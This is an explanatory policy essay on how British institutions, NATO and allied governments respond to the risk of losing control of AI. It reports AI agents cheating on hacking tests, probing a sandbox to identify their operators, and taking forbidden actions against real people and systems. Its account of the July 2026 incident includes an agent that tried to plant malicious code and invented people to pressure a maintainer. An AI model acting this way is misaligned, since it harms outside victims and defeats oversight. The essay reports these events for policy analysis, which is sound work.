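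In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said its scientists studied chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and how AI "could undermine human control", and did not judge free speech or bias. The AI Now Institute criticised the change in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). It saw the security institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a sign that the government wanted frontier AI for military use, despite the models' security flaws.

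The American institute was renamed CAISI four months later. The British institute also looks for hidden malicious behaviour in the leading American models, whereas CAISI's mission mentions only adversaries' systems.

### Staff, money and findings

The science department that housed the institute planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, enough to maintain its existing work (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million. If the institute spends that evenly over the three years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise to £100 million.

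By spring 2026 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT. Its staff come from the industry and the secret services. The institute lists a chief technology officer who once led a team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister. Its interim director in June had run AI work at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Two other directors have since replaced him.

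Many of the AI Security Institute's recent findings concern hacking. In May 2026 it reported that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. It also found that two Chinese open-weight models hacked about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, defenders have about half a year after a closed model's release to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar hacking ability.

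Other findings concern how well people can control AI. The institute's researchers put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide its location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, as well as one of its human operators. The researchers also found models cheating in all their tests of hacking ability. In September they reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. By then the institute had also seen an agent misbehave outside a simulation, though agents that misbehave in simulations may not do so elsewhere.

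### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving a system where AI agents were attempting a hacking exercise. They shut down the tests within about an hour, but some of the agents' misconduct had begun three days earlier. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

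The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the agents could do. The agents did not escape from the sandbox. The institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means. These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often models misbehave in ordinary use, but some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly.

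One possible excuse is that the model thought the exercise was not real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour. The researchers therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning suggests it believes it is in a simulation.

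The institute admitted that it had known the risks of internet access and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". If a government body that specialises in dangerous AI can make this mistake, a hospital or bank that uses agents for routine work could easily make it too.

### How the British government responded

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also objected to Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, taking a senior job at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency. Britain has more AI expertise in government than most countries, but some of its experts also work for AI companies.

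Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament three days later that known security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented that summer's incidents. He also wrote that the affected organisations had met their own countries' cybersecurity standards. These statements suggest that the people running an agent are better placed to prevent harm than its potential victims.

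In October the government began considering whether its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should address loss of control over AI. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also promised work on reporting near misses and on emergencies involving AI agents, which might spread faster than the disasters governments usually plan for. Narayan told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Following that advice would not have prevented the summer's incidents, because they all happened during testing or development.

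The official tone changed again in November, when the institute's directors warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Their main reason was that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, which brings AI closer to improving itself without people. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

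The directors' letter goes further than Narayan's statement in September. He described incidents that good security could have stopped, while the directors doubted whether anyone knows how to make future systems safe. The letter is a judgement about a trend, not a test result, and their organisation, which studies AI risk, has an interest in the subject being seen as important. But its staff have tested the models, and the directors stated their uncertainty.

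Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue a "Manchester Compact", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Under the compact, people would be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers would report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check developers' work. For now, he asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help.

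Britain's leaders have thus adopted the hazard frame but have not yet given anyone the power to stop a dangerous training run. They have also quickly changed their vocabulary. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the definition of superintelligent AI was still a matter of debate. By October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) described a country crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence". Narayan may have borrowed President Trump's name for AI, so the phrase is weak evidence of a new forecast.

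### MI5 and the defence reviews

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, had raised the possibility of losing control of AI a year before Burnham did. In his annual speech on threats to Britain on 16 October 2025, he first said that AI made MI5 more effective. He then said that terrorists used it for propaganda and to study targets, and that hostile states used it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). Finally, he said that MI5 needed to think about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

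McCallum called this a potential future risk and ruled out "Hollywood movie scenarios". He gave no date, probability or new evidence. He argued that AI might never mean people harm, but that it would be "reckless" to ignore its potential to cause harm. That is a significant step for a security service, which spends most of its time working out what people intend. An AI system with no hostile purpose and no foreign sponsor would not fit easily into its existing teams' work.

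Two strategies published four months before his speech had other priorities, and none of their plans depends on AGI. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, written by three outside reviewers, recommended that the armed forces use far more AI and autonomous systems. Its best-known AI project is a "digital targeting web", which will connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can find and strike targets faster. The government promised more than £1 billion for it and wanted it working by 2027. The review fits the tool frame, which makes sense for an army that has watched drones and software change the war in Ukraine. The National Security Strategy, published the same month, put more weight on sovereign technology and on keeping an edge over larger rivals, which is the asset frame.

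The newer Defence Investment Plan takes some account of McCallum's concern. According to Narayan's September statement, it provides £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. Together, they will cost about a ninth of what the government promised for the targeting web. The comparison is a little unfair, because a response team needs fewer expensive machines than a battlefield network and civilian departments pay for most British work on AI risk.

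### NATO

NATO has 32 members, owns few forces of its own and decides by consensus. Its main job in military technology is to make sure members' equipment works together, and it has approached AI the same way. The alliance adopted its first AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in July 2024, after chatbots made generative AI familiar. The new version calls for faster adoption, AI systems that can work together across the alliance, and a shared network for testing them. It also calls for members to guard against adversaries' use of AI, including for disinformation.

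NATO's Science and Technology Organization is a network of government and university researchers. Its trends report for 2025 to 2045 lists a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology among six broad developments. This puts AI in the asset frame, as something states compete over in a contest the allies should not lose.

NATO's purchases fit the view of AI as a tool better. In 2025 it bought a version of the Maven targeting and analysis software from the American company Palantir for its military headquarters. The software gives commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, which is useful whatever they think about AGI. The purchase took about six months, which is very fast for an alliance.

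The hazard frame does appear in "governability", one of the six principles for responsible use of AI that NATO adopted in 2021. Under it, people must be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. This is a sound rule for an ally's own drone, and it is close to what Trump later called controllability. But it covers only AI that members develop or use for defence, so it gives NATO no role when a company's experimental agent breaks into an ally's computers.

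NATO members agreed in 2014 that a serious cyberattack could lead them to invoke their promise of mutual defence, but that promise is meant for cases where there is an attacker. If an AI agent from a laboratory in California accidentally disabled a Dutch port, software from the Netherlands' most powerful ally would have caused the harm, and there would be no enemy to deter. NATO could still share technical warnings, but the company and the American authorities would have to stop the agent.

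### Australia, France and Japan

Something like this has already happened, on a much smaller scale, to Australia, an American ally outside NATO. The government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare data portal in June. Information Age reported that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". His government began planning stricter rules for AI.

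The three-month delay matters more than the damage. Britain's cyber bill would require hospitals and agencies to report attacks, and to report serious ones within 24 hours. However, victims cannot report attacks they do not know about. The developer is more likely to know, but in this case it was in another country. Burnham's proposal that developers report incidents quickly would address the problem if the United States accepted it.

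Australia had few experts of its own to call on. Its AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, only started work in 2026, and in May it agreed to share research and testing methods with the British institute. In defence, Australia had mostly treated AI as equipment. Australia, Britain and the United States, for example, have together used AI to analyse sonar data from patrol aircraft looking for submarines. The Medicare breach gave Australia's civilian ministers a reason to think about loss of control, which its defence planners had not needed to do.

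In January 2025 France created a national institute for evaluating AI and its security. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it jointly with the economy ministry. The institute coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and Inria, a computer science research centre that has worked with the British institute since 2024. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of language models, is French, and in early 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use its models. French leaders also worry about losing control of AI, but often they mean losing it to foreign companies.

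The Japanese defence ministry's first AI policy, published in July 2024, presents AI partly as an answer to a shrinking population and a shortage of recruits. The uses it describes for AI include finding targets, analysing intelligence and doing office work. In February 2024, the government also set up an AI safety institute inside an agency that promotes information technology. The institute works on testing and standards. As in Britain, the people who study AI's dangers and those who plan its military use work in different institutions.

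### Why the allies differ from Washington

The United States hosts most of the leading developers, so an American president who slows them down gives up jobs, tax revenue and possibly a lead over China. Burnham has less to lose because most of the industry is abroad, and even Google DeepMind, which is based in London, belongs to an American company. This makes it easier for him to demand caution but harder to enforce it.

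Allies depend on American models even for their own security. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan said when announcing the lab, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 supported this concern, because it covered every foreign national, including citizens of the closest allies. An ally may therefore fear losing access to frontier AI as much as it fears what the AI might do, and may invest in domestic developers while warning that the technology is moving too fast.

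Whether a science ministry or a security ministry is in charge matters less than one might expect. Britain's institute developed in a science department, yet its account of loss of control is close to MI5's, and both have included people who worked on AI for the intelligence services. Since the summer, responsibility for AI has moved closer to the centre of government, because Narayan now works partly from the Cabinet Office and attends Cabinet.

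Expertise seems to matter more. When the institute's directors wrote to Burnham, he repeated their conclusion to Parliament the next day and built a diplomatic plan around it. NATO has no comparable group that tests frontier models and can write directly to its leaders. But expertise alone does not explain the difference from Washington, since CAISI tests many of the same models for an administration that is much more worried about falling behind.

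Britain can also assess the best American models for itself only as long as their developers and the US government agree. In October the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".
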